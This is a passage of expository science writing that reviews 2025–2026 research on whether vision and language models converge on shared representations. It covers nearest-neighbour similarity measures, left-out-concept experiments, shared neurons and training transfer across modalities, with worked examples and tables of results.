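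### Mutual nearest neighbours, worked by hand

Nobody can compare the embeddings of two models number by number. The lists may have different lengths, and the twelfth number in one has nothing to do with the twelfth in the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compare neighbours. For each of $n$ captioned pictures, a program finds the $k$ other pictures with the closest embeddings and the $k$ other captions with the closest embeddings, and counts how many items are on both lists. If $N_k^{\text{img}}(i)$ and $N_k^{\text{text}}(i)$ are the two lists for item $i$, the score is

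$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{img}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

This measure, mutual $k$-nearest neighbours, is 1 if all the lists match and 0 if they have nothing in common.

An invented example with five items is enough to show how it behaves. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but here each is a single number, so the closest item is the one whose number differs least.

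| Item | Image model | Text model | Nearest picture | Nearest caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Mini from the side | 0 | 1 | Red taxi | Blue Mini |
| Red taxi from the front | 2 | 3 | Blue Mini | Red Mini |
| Blue Mini from the front | 3 | 0 | Red taxi | Red Mini |
| Dog | 10 | 10 | Puppy | Puppy |
| Puppy | 11 | 11 | Dog | Dog |

With $k = 1$, the nearest picture and the nearest caption match for the dog and the puppy but for none of the cars, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4. With $k = 2$, each car's two neighbours are the other two cars in both models, so each car scores 1. The dog's neighbours are the puppy and the blue Mini in the image model, and the puppy and the red taxi in the text model, so the dog scores 1/2. The puppy also scores 1/2. The overall score is 4/5, or 0.8.

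Some of this agreement is due to chance. Each item has $n-1$ possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.25 for $k = 1$ and 0.5 for $k = 2$. Rescaling the scores so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 gives 0.2 and 0.6. Both models separate cars from dogs, but the image model groups the cars by viewpoint and the text model groups them by make. The measured similarity therefore depends on whether we compare broad categories or the finer groupings within them.

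### How far the agreement goes

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia items and $k = 10$. Koepke and colleagues think this resembles the easy version of the example, because in so small a collection an item's closest neighbours are often only loosely related to it. They kept the same 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the score was 0.135 in the original collection, so on average the two lists shared between one and two of their ten neighbours. Among 15 million items from the web, the score was 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve queries. That is still far above chance, but identical representations would give the same neighbours in a collection of any size. Pairs of models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

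When the researchers scaled $k$ with the collection, keeping it at 1 percent of the collection's size, the score for pictures and captions stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. Video and audio showed the same pattern.

Short captions leave out most of a picture, which could explain why text models don't match vision models on the details. Koepke and colleagues tested this by having a Google Gemini model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement rose with caption length, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models then reached 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between two good vision models, on a measure that ranks all pairs of items by distance and compares the rankings. Within single ImageNet categories, they reached 77 to 85 percent. This is some evidence against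 the idea that the models disagree mostly about details, because pictures in the same category differ mainly in their details.

The trend matters most for the claim that today's models are on a path to general intelligence. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, newer models that outperform those in the original study do not continue its upward trend. Predicting the newer models' average similarity to the vision models for every one of them would have been more accurate than extending the trend line. On two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. The researchers compared every language model with the same vision models, up to the largest DINOv2, so better vision models might still raise the scores.

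*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) had shown two months earlier that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the embeddings are unrelated, which is a different objection. One cause is the width of the models. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares two whole tables of pairwise similarities at once, has a chance level that grows roughly with $d/n$, where $d$ is the embedding length and $n$ the number of items. The other cause is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

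Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, repeat the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers, and find a threshold $c$ that the shuffled data rarely exceed. A raw score $s$ then becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\, 0\right)$$

For example, the correction shrinks a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25 to 0.07. Once corrected, measures of overall similarity lost most of their convergence, while the mutual nearest neighbours measure still trended upward. The distances between neighbours did not converge. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, meaning which items are close to each other.

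Koepke and colleagues dispute that the neighbourhoods surviving Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance are "local". Ten neighbours among about a thousand items is again 1 percent of the collection, so they consider these neighbourhoods coarse categories. The correction does not address this objection, because chance agreement at that scale is only about 0.01.

Another problem, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), is that the two kinds of measure differ in more than scale. Mutual nearest neighbours compares only which items are close, while measures such as CKA also depend on how similar they are. To get a global measure that ignores distances, You and colleagues connect all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of $n-1$ links, then count the links that two models have in common. In the five-item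 example, the image model's network links the red Mini to the taxi, the taxi to the blue Mini, the blue Mini to the dog and the dog to the puppy. The text model's network has two of these four links, so the score is 0.5.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this score generally rose with model size, much as the mutual nearest-neighbour score did, and the two measures were almost perfectly correlated. You and colleagues take this as evidence that relations also converge at the global scale. But the correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the shortest network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of a network meant to capture global structure.

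You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two models' distances match:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

$D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and practically zero at $\tau = 0.01$. The scores at those three settings fell to about 84, 37 and 6 percent of their original values, with little difference between the local and global measures. The formula made a decline inevitable, so it is more telling that the rise in scores with model size also flattened as the test became stricter. This evidence suggests that larger models are increasingly alike in which things they represent as related, but not to the same extent in how closely they relate them. You and colleagues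 found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models. However, their results for images come from the 1,024 Wikipedia items that Koepke and colleagues consider too few.

### When one representation can be mapped onto another

A multimodal model depends less on whether concepts have similar neighbours in its vision and language embeddings than on whether an adapter can translate between the two sets. The simplest adapter is a linear map, a single matrix like the one in the first LLaVA. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) shows when a linear map can turn one model's embedding of every concept into the other's.

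Let $v_i$ be the first model's embedding of concept $i$ and $w_i$ the second's. The embedding of "zebra" in a vision model, for instance, is the average over many pictures of zebras. A linear map from every $v_i$ to its $w_i$ exists exactly when, for all numbers $a_i$,

$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \sum_i a_i w_i = 0$$

In words, any way of building one concept out of others in the first model must also work in the second. If "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the first, it must in the second too. If every pair of concepts meets the stricter condition of having the same similarity in both models, $v_i \cdot v_j = w_i \cdot w_j$, there is guaranteed to be a map that also preserves distances.

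Two models can share some analogies even if no linear map turns one model's representations into the other's, as a small example by Gideoni and colleagues shows. Suppose one model represents the concepts A, B, C and D by the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another represents them by the pairs (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2). "A is to B as C is to D" holds in both, since B minus A equals D minus C. But D is four times A only in the first model, since four times (1, 1) is (4, 4). A linear map would preserve that multiple, so none can turn the single numbers into the pairs. The second number in each pair represents information that the first model lacks, such as the lighting in a photograph. A linear map does exist in the other direction, since it only has to drop the second number.

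To see whether real models meet these conditions, Gideoni and colleagues first compared similarities in COCO, a set of everyday photographs with five captions each. In a vision model, two city scenes had a similarity of 0.96, but their captions had a similarity of 0.44. One caption was about red double-decker buses and the other about an old building with a spire at night. Two photographs of small birds on branches had an image similarity of −0.06, although their captions had a similarity of 0.97. Image and caption similarities differed by more than 0.4 in about 2 percent of cases. The typical difference between a vision model and a text model was 3.3 times that between two text models, and still 2.9 times for CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained to match each other.

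These ratios need some caution, because each baseline pair is a larger and a smaller version of the same model. Less closely related models differed much more. CLIP's image encoder differed from the vision model DINOv3 by 10.9 times the baseline, so by this measure two vision models can be less alike than a vision model and a text model. Similarity evidently depends a great deal on how a model learned, as well as on its modality.

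The second test used analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". The team collected pictures for 746 concepts and checked 15,455 analogies by computing, for example, queen − king + man and seeing whether "woman" was among the ten concepts nearest to the result. All the text models succeeded more than 75 percent of the time, and all the vision models less than 45 percent. However, many of the concepts, such as countries and cities, are hard to capture in a picture. The vision models also improved slightly with size.

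Gideoni and colleagues conclude that no linear map can match the concepts of vision and language models. But an analogy that holds in text and fails in images rules out only a linear map from text embeddings to image embeddings. Adapters like LLaVA's go from images to text, which is the direction that worked in the example with pairs of numbers. The analogy test therefore shows that the two kinds of model differ, but not that such an adapter must fail.

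### Leaving out the zebras

Gideoni and colleagues also tested adapters directly. They trained vision-language models in the usual way but removed a few concepts from the paired images and text. If zebras were removed, for example, the image classifier could still recognise them and the language model could still say what a zebra is. If the two models' representations match, the combined model should be able to name a zebra in a photograph, whereas an adapter that had only memorised pairs would fail.

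For the small models, the researchers connected a frozen image classifier to a frozen GPT-2. They removed zebras, bananas, pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes from COCO by deleting every image-caption pair whose caption mentioned one or whose image appeared to contain one. They tested the models on about 100 photographs of each concept. For a larger test, they trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with a vision encoder that had learned only from images, and left out 15 concepts, five at a time.

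| Model | Concepts left out | Full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that matches images to text | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small model that writes captions | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

More powerful, nonlinear adapters hardly helped the small captioning model, which still named at most 2.2 percent of the missing concepts. LLaVA may have done better because of its size, or because some examples slipped through the filter. At one point the researchers filtered out "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush", and the roughly 20 pairs that remained made the model detect toothbrushes much more often. A stricter filter cut accuracy on the missing concepts by about half.

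This is a serious problem for the premise that current models use in one modality what they learned in another, at least for models assembled in this way. The language model had plenty of knowledge about zebras, but the combined model mostly could not apply it to a picture. However, LLaVA described one zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe", so information about the stripes and something of the animal's shape had reached the language model, even though the name was wrong. The test misses this kind of partial transfer because it counts only the right name as success.

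This task is not trivial for people either. The experiment resembles Molyneux's problem, the philosophical question of whether someone born blind who gains sight could recognise by eye what they knew only by touch. Gideoni and colleagues cite evidence that such people can do so a few days after gaining sight. The models failed without examples pairing a concept's name with its picture, but about 20 such pairs helped a great deal with toothbrushes. Comparing how quickly people and models learn may therefore be fairer than testing for instant recognition.

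Gideoni and colleagues suspect that poorly matched representations cause other failures too. They trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders. Versions whose encoders were more similar to the language model did better on tests that vision-language models often fail, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. On two tests of visual reasoning, similarity and performance were almost unrelated. The evidence is only correlational, and the researchers say they have not shown that better matching would fix the failures.

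### Models trained on both modalities together

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vision and language networks trained separately, sometimes with an adapter added later. Many recent models are trained on text and images together, so the results may not apply to them.

Gideoni and colleagues' most general argument would apply to jointly trained models too. They attribute the mismatch to the data, because pictures and sentences contain different information, and neither scale nor a better adapter can recover what is missing. The caption "green", for instance, does not give the exact shade, and joint training cannot change that. Huh and colleagues had conceded the same limit for other senses, noting that touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour. The COCO comparison is consistent with this, since CLIP's two encoders matched only slightly better than separately trained ones.

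But the failure with zebras came from a missing connection between the two networks, each of which had enough information to tell a zebra from a giraffe. Joint training might supply that connection, because the same weights would process the word "zebra" and pictures of zebras from the beginning. It might not, particularly in models that reserve some of their weights for a single modality. Gideoni and colleagues did not test this. The left-out-concept experiment used jointly trained models only as a reference, without removing the concepts from their training data.

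Researchers could test this directly by training a unified model from scratch on text about zebras and uncaptioned pictures of zebras, but never on the two together. If the model could then name the animal in a picture, the left-out-concept result would reflect a weakness of adapters. Failure would greatly strengthen the sceptics' claim that abilities depend on form. CLIP cannot be used for this test because it has two separate networks and learns only from image-text pairs.

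### Neurons that respond across modalities

Other researchers look for individual units in a network that respond to the same concept in several modalities. In 2021 a study of CLIP reported "multimodal neurons", which respond to the same celebrity or symbol, for example, in both text and images. The finding was striking, but CLIP had learned to match pictures with captions, so one would expect it to have units that link the two.

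In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for overlap between the neurons active in text-only language models and those active in vision-language models. They counted a neuron (one row or column of a weight matrix) as active if switching it off noticeably changed the model's output embedding. The text-only models worked on arithmetic word problems, and the vision-language models on geometry problems with diagrams. In one pair from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, 4,703 of the 6,312 neurons active in either model were active in both (74.5 percent).

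Switching off the shared neurons reduced the accuracy of three vision-language models to zero on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images. Switching off the same number of random neurons reduced accuracy less. Amplifying single neurons made certain words more frequent. For one neuron, these were words about algebra and numbers, and for another, they were "cube", "square" and "round".

The overlap is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems. Both Qwen models inherited their neurons from the same family of language models, and Cui and colleagues count only neurons that correspond one to one in that shared backbone. Further training on images apparently left most of the neurons in use, which does not show that two networks arrived at the same solution independently. Cui and colleagues do report overlap between models with different backbones, but it is smaller. An accuracy of exactly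 zero could also mean that the damaged models no longer produced usable answers of any kind. The experiment does support the claim that a vision-language model solves problems with diagrams largely by using machinery it inherited from text. This reuse across modalities depends on the vision encoder producing something the machinery can work with.

### Similar representations, different reasoning

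Even if two models' embeddings matched closely, the models might use them differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the embeddings whether the model's answer would be right. The average CKA similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so the models encoded the problems in similar ways but then processed them differently.

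The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most of them got right (0.830), although the reverse was true in mathematics. If similarity came from an accurate picture of reality, we would expect it to be highest where the models succeed. Untrained networks with random weights were also more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones were (0.612), so some of the similarity must come from the architecture and the inputs. All 16 models process only text, so the results do not directly concern vision, but there is little reason to expect a vision model and a language model to reason more alike than two language models do.

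Usama and Chang also found that the embeddings contain information the models barely use. A classifier trained on one model's embeddings predicted whether another model would answer correctly with 66 percent accuracy, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant part of the embeddings changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of the answers. Because the classifier did only slightly better than guessing, this is weaker evidence than the drop in similarity between earlier and later layers.

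The original hypothesis also faces philosophical objections. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations could not converge on the "statistical model of reality", because that model is not itself a representation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between models doesn't establish what either model represents. They borrow a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that dogs activate some internal state, and that horses seen in poor light do too. The state might represent dogs, in which case the horses are errors, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse". Finding a second network with a state that responds to exactly the same things doesn't tell us which it is.

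Landau and Keren, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, answer that a state's content depends on its function, including what the rest of the system does with it. If the state makes a robot fetch a dog lead, and fetching one for a horse counts as a failure that further learning would correct, then the state is about dogs. Researchers would have to trace which parts of a network use a state and how that use contributes to success or failure on a task. Switching off neurons is a crude way to begin. The zebra experiment also covers part of this because, unlike a similarity score, it tests whether the language model can use what the vision encoder supplies.

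## Does training on one kind of data improve ability in another?

Similar embeddings and shared neurons are indirect evidence, because they describe a model after training. Researchers can also change the training data and see which abilities change. DeepMind's Gato, presented in 2022, was an early model that raised this issue. It used a single set of weights for about 600 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm, and some people took it as a sign that general intelligence was close. But a network that learns 600 tasks without any of them helping another is hardly more general than the bundle of forty narrow models. The case for Gato's generality would be stronger if training on captioning had also made it better at chatting.

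### How to measure training transfer

Training transfer is the change in a model's ability in one modality when training data from another is added. To measure it, researchers train two models from scratch with the same architecture, settings and images, but also train one of them on text. If the model trained on text is better with images, the added text must be the reason. Starting from a pretrained language model would make the comparison less clear, because both models would already have learned from text.

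The model with the added text also gets more training overall, which may help by itself. And most vision tests consist of questions in words, so training on text may improve a model's understanding of the question rather than the picture. Testing models on generating images without a prompt avoids this problem because it involves no words.

The usual measure of language ability in these experiments is perplexity. If a model gives the correct tokens of an unfamiliar text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its perplexity is

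$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/16 has a perplexity of 16, as if it were guessing among 16 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The counterpart for image generation is diffusion loss, which measures the model's error in removing noise.

### Text helps images more than images help text

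The most thorough experiments of this kind are in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (August 2026). The researchers trained models of 2.3 billion parameters and distinguished three abilities: language, image understanding (producing text from images) and image generation. In the first experiment, they trained every model on 50 billion tokens of image data plus 0, 12.5, 33, 75 or 200 billion tokens of web text, so text made up between 0 and 80 percent of the total. To measure image understanding, they briefly trained each model to answer questions about pictures and then tested it on 16 benchmarks.

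Each increase in training text improved scores in all four groups of benchmarks, with the largest relative gains on questions that need outside knowledge and on reading text and charts in images. Better language ability could explain much of this, but it less easily explains why the diffusion loss also fell when the models generated images without a prompt. More training overall might explain that drop, since the model with the most text had trained on five times as many tokens as the one with none.

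The team then ran the same kind of test in the other directions, again keeping one kind of data at 50 billion tokens and adding as many as 200 billion tokens of another.

| Data held fixed | Data added | Effect on the ability held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Image understanding or generation | Text | Clear improvement in both |
| Image generation | Image understanding | Clear improvement |
| Text | Image understanding | Slight decline |
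| Text | Image generation | Small ups and downs |
| Image understanding | Image generation | Small ups and downs |

Training on text therefore improves both image understanding and image generation. Training on image understanding also improves generation, but training on generation does little for understanding or language. The researchers found the same pattern with three other ways of representing images, including raw pixels. This matters because their default image encoder, SigLIP 2, was trained on captions, which might have made text look more helpful than it is.

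The asymmetry seems to count against the idea that the three abilities draw on one general understanding of the world. A network that has learned to draw thousands of bicycles must have learned a lot about how bicycles look, so we might expect it to answer questions about them better. The team's explanation is that standard benchmarks mostly test broad categories, which don't require the fine detail a model learns by drawing.

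### A model that never drew anything yellow

Real photographs and captions mix many things at once, so the researchers also rendered about a million artificial scenes of simple coloured objects, using an extended version of an existing program called CLEVR. Each scene came with a caption, some questions and answers, and a prompt for generating it. This let them remove one concept from one kind of training. For example, a model might be trained to answer questions about yellow objects but never to draw them. They compared it with a control model that had no examples of yellow in either kind of training.

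A model trained to answer questions about yellow was no better than the control at drawing a yellow object, and models trained to draw yellow objects could not answer questions about them. The results for shapes were the same. Training on questions about spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects did help models draw. Of these three skills, training on drawing improved only counting, and only slightly.

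The models' failure with colours and shapes resembles the zebra experiment by Gideoni and colleagues. But separately trained networks can't explain this failure, because a single network learned both tasks from scratch. Sharing weights doesn't guarantee transfer either. A larger model trained by Tong and colleagues learned which groups of weights to use for each token, and it used nearly the same groups to interpret images as to generate them.

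The models had nevertheless learned more than the first test showed. The team trained them for another 2,000 steps on data that included the missing concept and tested them every 200 steps. Models that had previously drawn a colour or shape learned to answer questions about it much faster than the control, and their accuracy averaged 13 to 27 percentage points higher over the whole period. Models that had answered questions about a colour learned to draw it no faster than the control, and for shapes the advantage was small. So learning to generate images helped the models learn to answer questions later, although it had contributed almost nothing in the experiments with real data. By Chollet's standard, this faster learning is better evidence of generality than immediate success would have been.

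### Plain blue pictures make a better language model

Another experiment casts doubt on whether training transfer is always a transfer of knowledge. Researchers trained models on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion tokens of images, varying how complicated the images were. They compared each model's perplexity with that of a model trained on the text alone.

| Images used alongside the text | Change in text perplexity |
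|---|---|
| A single solid colour | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video frames | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

Training on images like a plain blue rectangle, which contain no information about English, improved a model's English, while training on photographs made it slightly worse. Similarly, text in which every word was one letter repeated a few times improved image generation more than real web text did. To check whether the extra tokens alone were responsible, the researchers ran a version in which the network processed the second modality but did not learn from it. It performed about as well as a model trained on one modality.

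According to the team, learning a second task helps the first in some general way, but a difficult second task also takes up capacity that the first one needs. They don't know exactly what the general benefit is, but it clearly isn't knowledge, because strings of repeated letters also provide it. The same benefit may therefore explain part of the earlier finding that web text improves image generation. It is unlikely to explain the gains on questions that need outside knowledge, because repeated letters don't teach a model science.

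Whether training on images helps or hurts language depends on the network's design as much as on the data. The figures above come from models with separate feed-forward weights for text and images but shared attention. When text and the same plain-coloured images shared all the weights, perplexity rose by 0.272 instead of falling by 0.211. Separating attention as well removed most of the benefit, and with nothing shared there was no effect, as expected.

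### Does image data harm language?

Tong and colleagues, whose study appeared five months earlier, had concluded that images themselves were mostly not the cause of worse text prediction. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. The model trained with uncaptioned video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the text-only model did. The model trained with captioned images did worst. The researchers attributed this to the wording of captions, which differs from that of web pages, and found that kinds of captions less similar to web text worsened prediction more.

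*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* gives the same explanation for the slight decline with image-understanding data. The two studies' findings differ on images without captions. The photographs that raised perplexity by 0.075 were mostly uncaptioned, so caption wording can't be the main reason for the rise. The team attributes it to competition for capacity. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that Tong and colleagues trained on ten times as much text, but neither study tested this.

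The disagreement is also small. Comparable models in the later study have perplexities between about 15 and 19, so a rise of 0.075 is less than half a percent. The direction of the effect also varies within the earlier study. In a separate comparison at the largest training budget, an ordinary multimodal model predicted text slightly better than a text-only one, with a perplexity of 13.3 against 13.6. Among networks with many specialised groups of weights, the text-only model did better, with 12.0 against 12.3. Images seem to have little effect on text prediction as long as each modality has some weights of its own.

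All the models trained on additional kinds of data did slightly worse relative to the text-only model on a private collection of notes, which resembled the training text less than the web pages did. Tong and colleagues call this a possible minor trade-off and expect it to shrink with more training.

### Early and late joining

Most vision-language models start as language models and are trained on images only later. The August study tested whether this matters by training every model on a trillion tokens. Some models trained on text and images together from the beginning, and others had 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of text first. The later the images came, the worse the models did on most visual tests, while the benefit to language of starting with text levelled off after about 600 billion tokens. But the comparison is flawed because the models that got images last also got far fewer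 of them, 100 billion visual tokens at the extreme compared with 500 billion for the models that had them from the start.

A second experiment corrected for this by training every model on the same further 200 billion tokens, half text and half visual data, after an initial 0 to 800 billion tokens of text. In models that had trained on more text first, the weights reserved for images produced weaker outputs. These models also directed less attention to the image patches, both when describing pictures and when generating them. The researchers call this "vision laziness" and think that such models rely on their language priors, meaning what they expect from text alone.

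The formula for the loss suggests why this might happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct caption is "a yellow banana" and an untrained model gives "banana" a probability of 0.01 after "a yellow". Its loss is 4.6, which it can reduce a great deal by learning to use the picture. A good language model might give "banana" a probability of 0.6 without the picture, for a loss of only 0.5, so training pushes it much less toward using the picture. Still, the evidence that models underuse pictures is indirect, because a weak signal inside a network can carry as much information as a strong one.

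Training on one modality at a time did not work well either. None of the six possible orders of text, image understanding and image generation matched joint training on visual tasks. Starting with images, as infants do, gave no overall advantage. The models tended to lose abilities gained in earlier stages, and mixing in some of the old data helped only a little.

The researchers checked their main findings on models trained on 2 trillion tokens, with 13.5 billion parameters, of which about 1.5 billion are active for each token. In these runs, the late-joining model was trained on as many visual tokens as the others, but all in the last 40 percent of training. GenEval, in the last column, tests whether generated pictures match their prompts.

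| Training | Language accuracy (%) | Questions about images (%) | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% text, 25% understanding, 25% generation, joint from the start | 52.86 | 41.42 | 0.467 |
| The same mixture, images only after 60% of training | 51.78 | 40.66 | 0.471 |
| 70% text, 25% understanding, 5% generation, joint from the start | 54.31 | 43.08 | 0.482 |

When the amount of visual data is equal, the disadvantage of joining late shrinks to about one percentage point, and the late-joining model scored slightly higher on GenEval. Differences this small are hard to trust because scores in the team's smaller models varied by a point or more without any clear pattern. Their score on image questions went from 36.1 to 35.0 to 36.8 percent as the share of text rose from 20 to 30 to 40 percent. The researchers also used only one random seed. This evidence does not establish their claim that early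 joining is necessary.

The check is stronger evidence for the asymmetry. The model in the last row had a fifth as much image-generation training as the model in the first row, but followed prompts slightly better. Its diffusion loss was somewhat worse, so the extra training did help by that measure. The researchers note that these results may not hold at the scale of the leading models. They speculate that a network with over a trillion parameters might learn to use image generation as an internal simulator and reason better because of it.

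### How text prepares a model for vision

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the kind of text a language model is trained on affects its later visual ability. They trained over a hundred language models on different mixtures of text, then connected each to an image encoder and trained it briefly on pictures. The visual training was the same each time, so differences in visual ability had to come from the text.

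Descriptions of scenes and objects helped, but a small amount was enough. Adding more code, mathematics and scientific writing kept improving the results until they made up about 75 percent of the text. The best mixture contained roughly 60 percent reasoning-heavy text and 15 percent text about the visible world. The effect was modest, with average scores ranging from 30.7 to 32.7 percent across the 24 mixtures compared.

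Han and colleagues conclude that language training gives models a general reasoning skill that they can apply to pictures. The benefit appeared with three image encoders, two of which had been trained only on images. Perception, such as recognising things or reading small print, depended more on the encoder and later visual training. Broad web text did best for perception, but no particular kind of text reliably improved it. The division between reasoning and perception is rough, since a model can answer some "visual reasoning" questions without the picture.

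*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The researchers further trained vision-language models on text only, using about 3,800 geometric theorems. For each theorem, the training text stated when it applies, gave counterexamples, and explained how to match its terms to the parts of a figure. For example, a circle's radius and a tangent form a right angle only at the point where the tangent touches the circle. The researchers then tested the models on GeoQA, a set of geometry problems with diagrams.

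| Model | Before (%) | After worked problems (%) | After theorems, all layers trained (%) | After theorems, only feed-forward layers trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.5 | 38.8 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36.0 | 34.6 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 23.2 | 31.9 | 35.7 | 36.7 |

The 7-billion-parameter model improved by 20 points without any new pictures. This suggests that it used in one modality what it had learned in another, but Peng and colleagues extracted the theorems from GeoQA's own training problems, so the models studied the same geometry that the test covers. The smaller Qwen model gained at most 6 points, and nothing when the researchers trained all its layers. It would also help to know how the trained models do without the diagrams, because if they still solved most of the problems, the transfer would have been from text to text.

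### How images can change the way a model handles text

Transfer from images to text is rarer than the reverse, and the clearest case is in finding information in long texts, a skill that has little to do with how things look. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models are sometimes better at this than the language models they were built from. On one text-only task, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was right 62.6 percent of the time and its vision-language version 76.0 percent.

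To find out why, the researchers trained a small transformer on puzzles like this: "Red circle, green triangle, blue square. The circle is item A, the triangle is item B, the square is item C. Which item is green?" The model has to connect "green" with "triangle" and "triangle" with "item B". This is called binding, and a network can do it in at least two ways. With positional binding, it registers that "green" and "triangle" are both in the second pair and picks the item in the matching position. It never represents a green triangle. With symbolic binding, it links the colour to the shape and uses the shape, rather than its position, to find the item. Both methods give "item B", so accuracy on short lists doesn't show which one the network uses.

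Long lists can help distinguish positional binding from matching by content. Positional binding tends to fail on them because a network trained on only eight pairs has never had to use position 17, whereas matching by content works at any length. The text-trained model was perfect on lists of up to eight objects, but its accuracy dropped to 37.2 percent on longer ones. The researchers then trained it on the same puzzles with pictures of the shapes instead of words, and finally on a mixture of pictures and text. Although the training examples still never contained more than eight objects, its accuracy on long text lists rose to 69.5 percent.

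Buzeta and colleagues also examined the change inside the network. They ran the network on two versions of a puzzle in which the positions differed, copied internal states from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer followed the position or the content. The text-trained model relied almost entirely on position, and the image-trained one mostly on content. They attribute this difference to the fact that a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture. Because position is useless as a guide, they argue, the network has to learn symbolic binding, and it continues to use it when it returns to text.

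Images also make the input longer, which could itself have helped with long lists. As a control, the researchers inserted meaningless tokens between the words instead of using images. This raised accuracy from 37.2 to 57.5 percent, nearly two thirds of the improvement that images gave. With both images and meaningless tokens, accuracy reached 83.6 percent. Images evidently helped by more than lengthening the input, but perhaps any training that makes position unreliable, including training on the right kind of text, would have the same effect.

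The researchers found a similar shift in the released Qwen models. In the third generation, the ratio of symbolic to positional binding was 1.82 in the language model and 2.46 in the vision-language version. The difference was smaller in the two earlier generations (1.38 versus 1.50, and 1.22 versus 1.28). These comparisons are less conclusive than the small experiment, because the versions may differ in more than their exposure to images.

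The model carried over a method from pictures to text here, rather than facts about shapes. Positional binding is a shortcut in the sense used earlier, and training in a second modality broke the regularity it relied on. This gives some support to the idea that more modalities make a model more general, and it is a better argument for that idea than breadth alone.

### Whether language deserves most of the credit

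A sceptic could accept nearly all these results and still argue that most of the generality comes from language rather than multimodality, with the encoder only adding another kind of input. Training on text improved every visual ability, reasoning-heavy text improved visual reasoning, and theorems in text improved geometry with diagrams. The neurons that Cui and colleagues found essential for solving diagram problems were mostly inherited from a language model.

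Adding vision can even reduce a language model's abilities. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) reports that vision-language models are sometimes worse at reasoning in text than the language models they were built from. The vision-language models often begin correctly and then miscopy a number or drop a condition. To try to improve their reasoning, the researchers ran the original language model on solved problems, with and without the reasoning steps, and recorded how the steps changed its internal state when it gave the answer. They then added the average change to the vision-language model's internal state as it worked.

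The average scores of two vision-language models on six benchmarks rose from 66.6 to 68.3 percent and from 67.8 to 69.0 percent. Three of the benchmarks involve pictures, although the recorded problems contained only text. Applying the same procedure to the vision-language models themselves helped less, raising the averages to 67.5 and 68.3 percent. The gains are small, but they fit the sceptic's view that the models could reason before they were trained on images and that this ability became harder to use afterwards.

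If a model learns to reason from code and proofs and then reasons better about pictures, its ability does not depend entirely on the form of the problem. Sceptics who point to this transfer therefore concede a point the favourable argument depends on. They dispute only that adding modalities is what makes models general.

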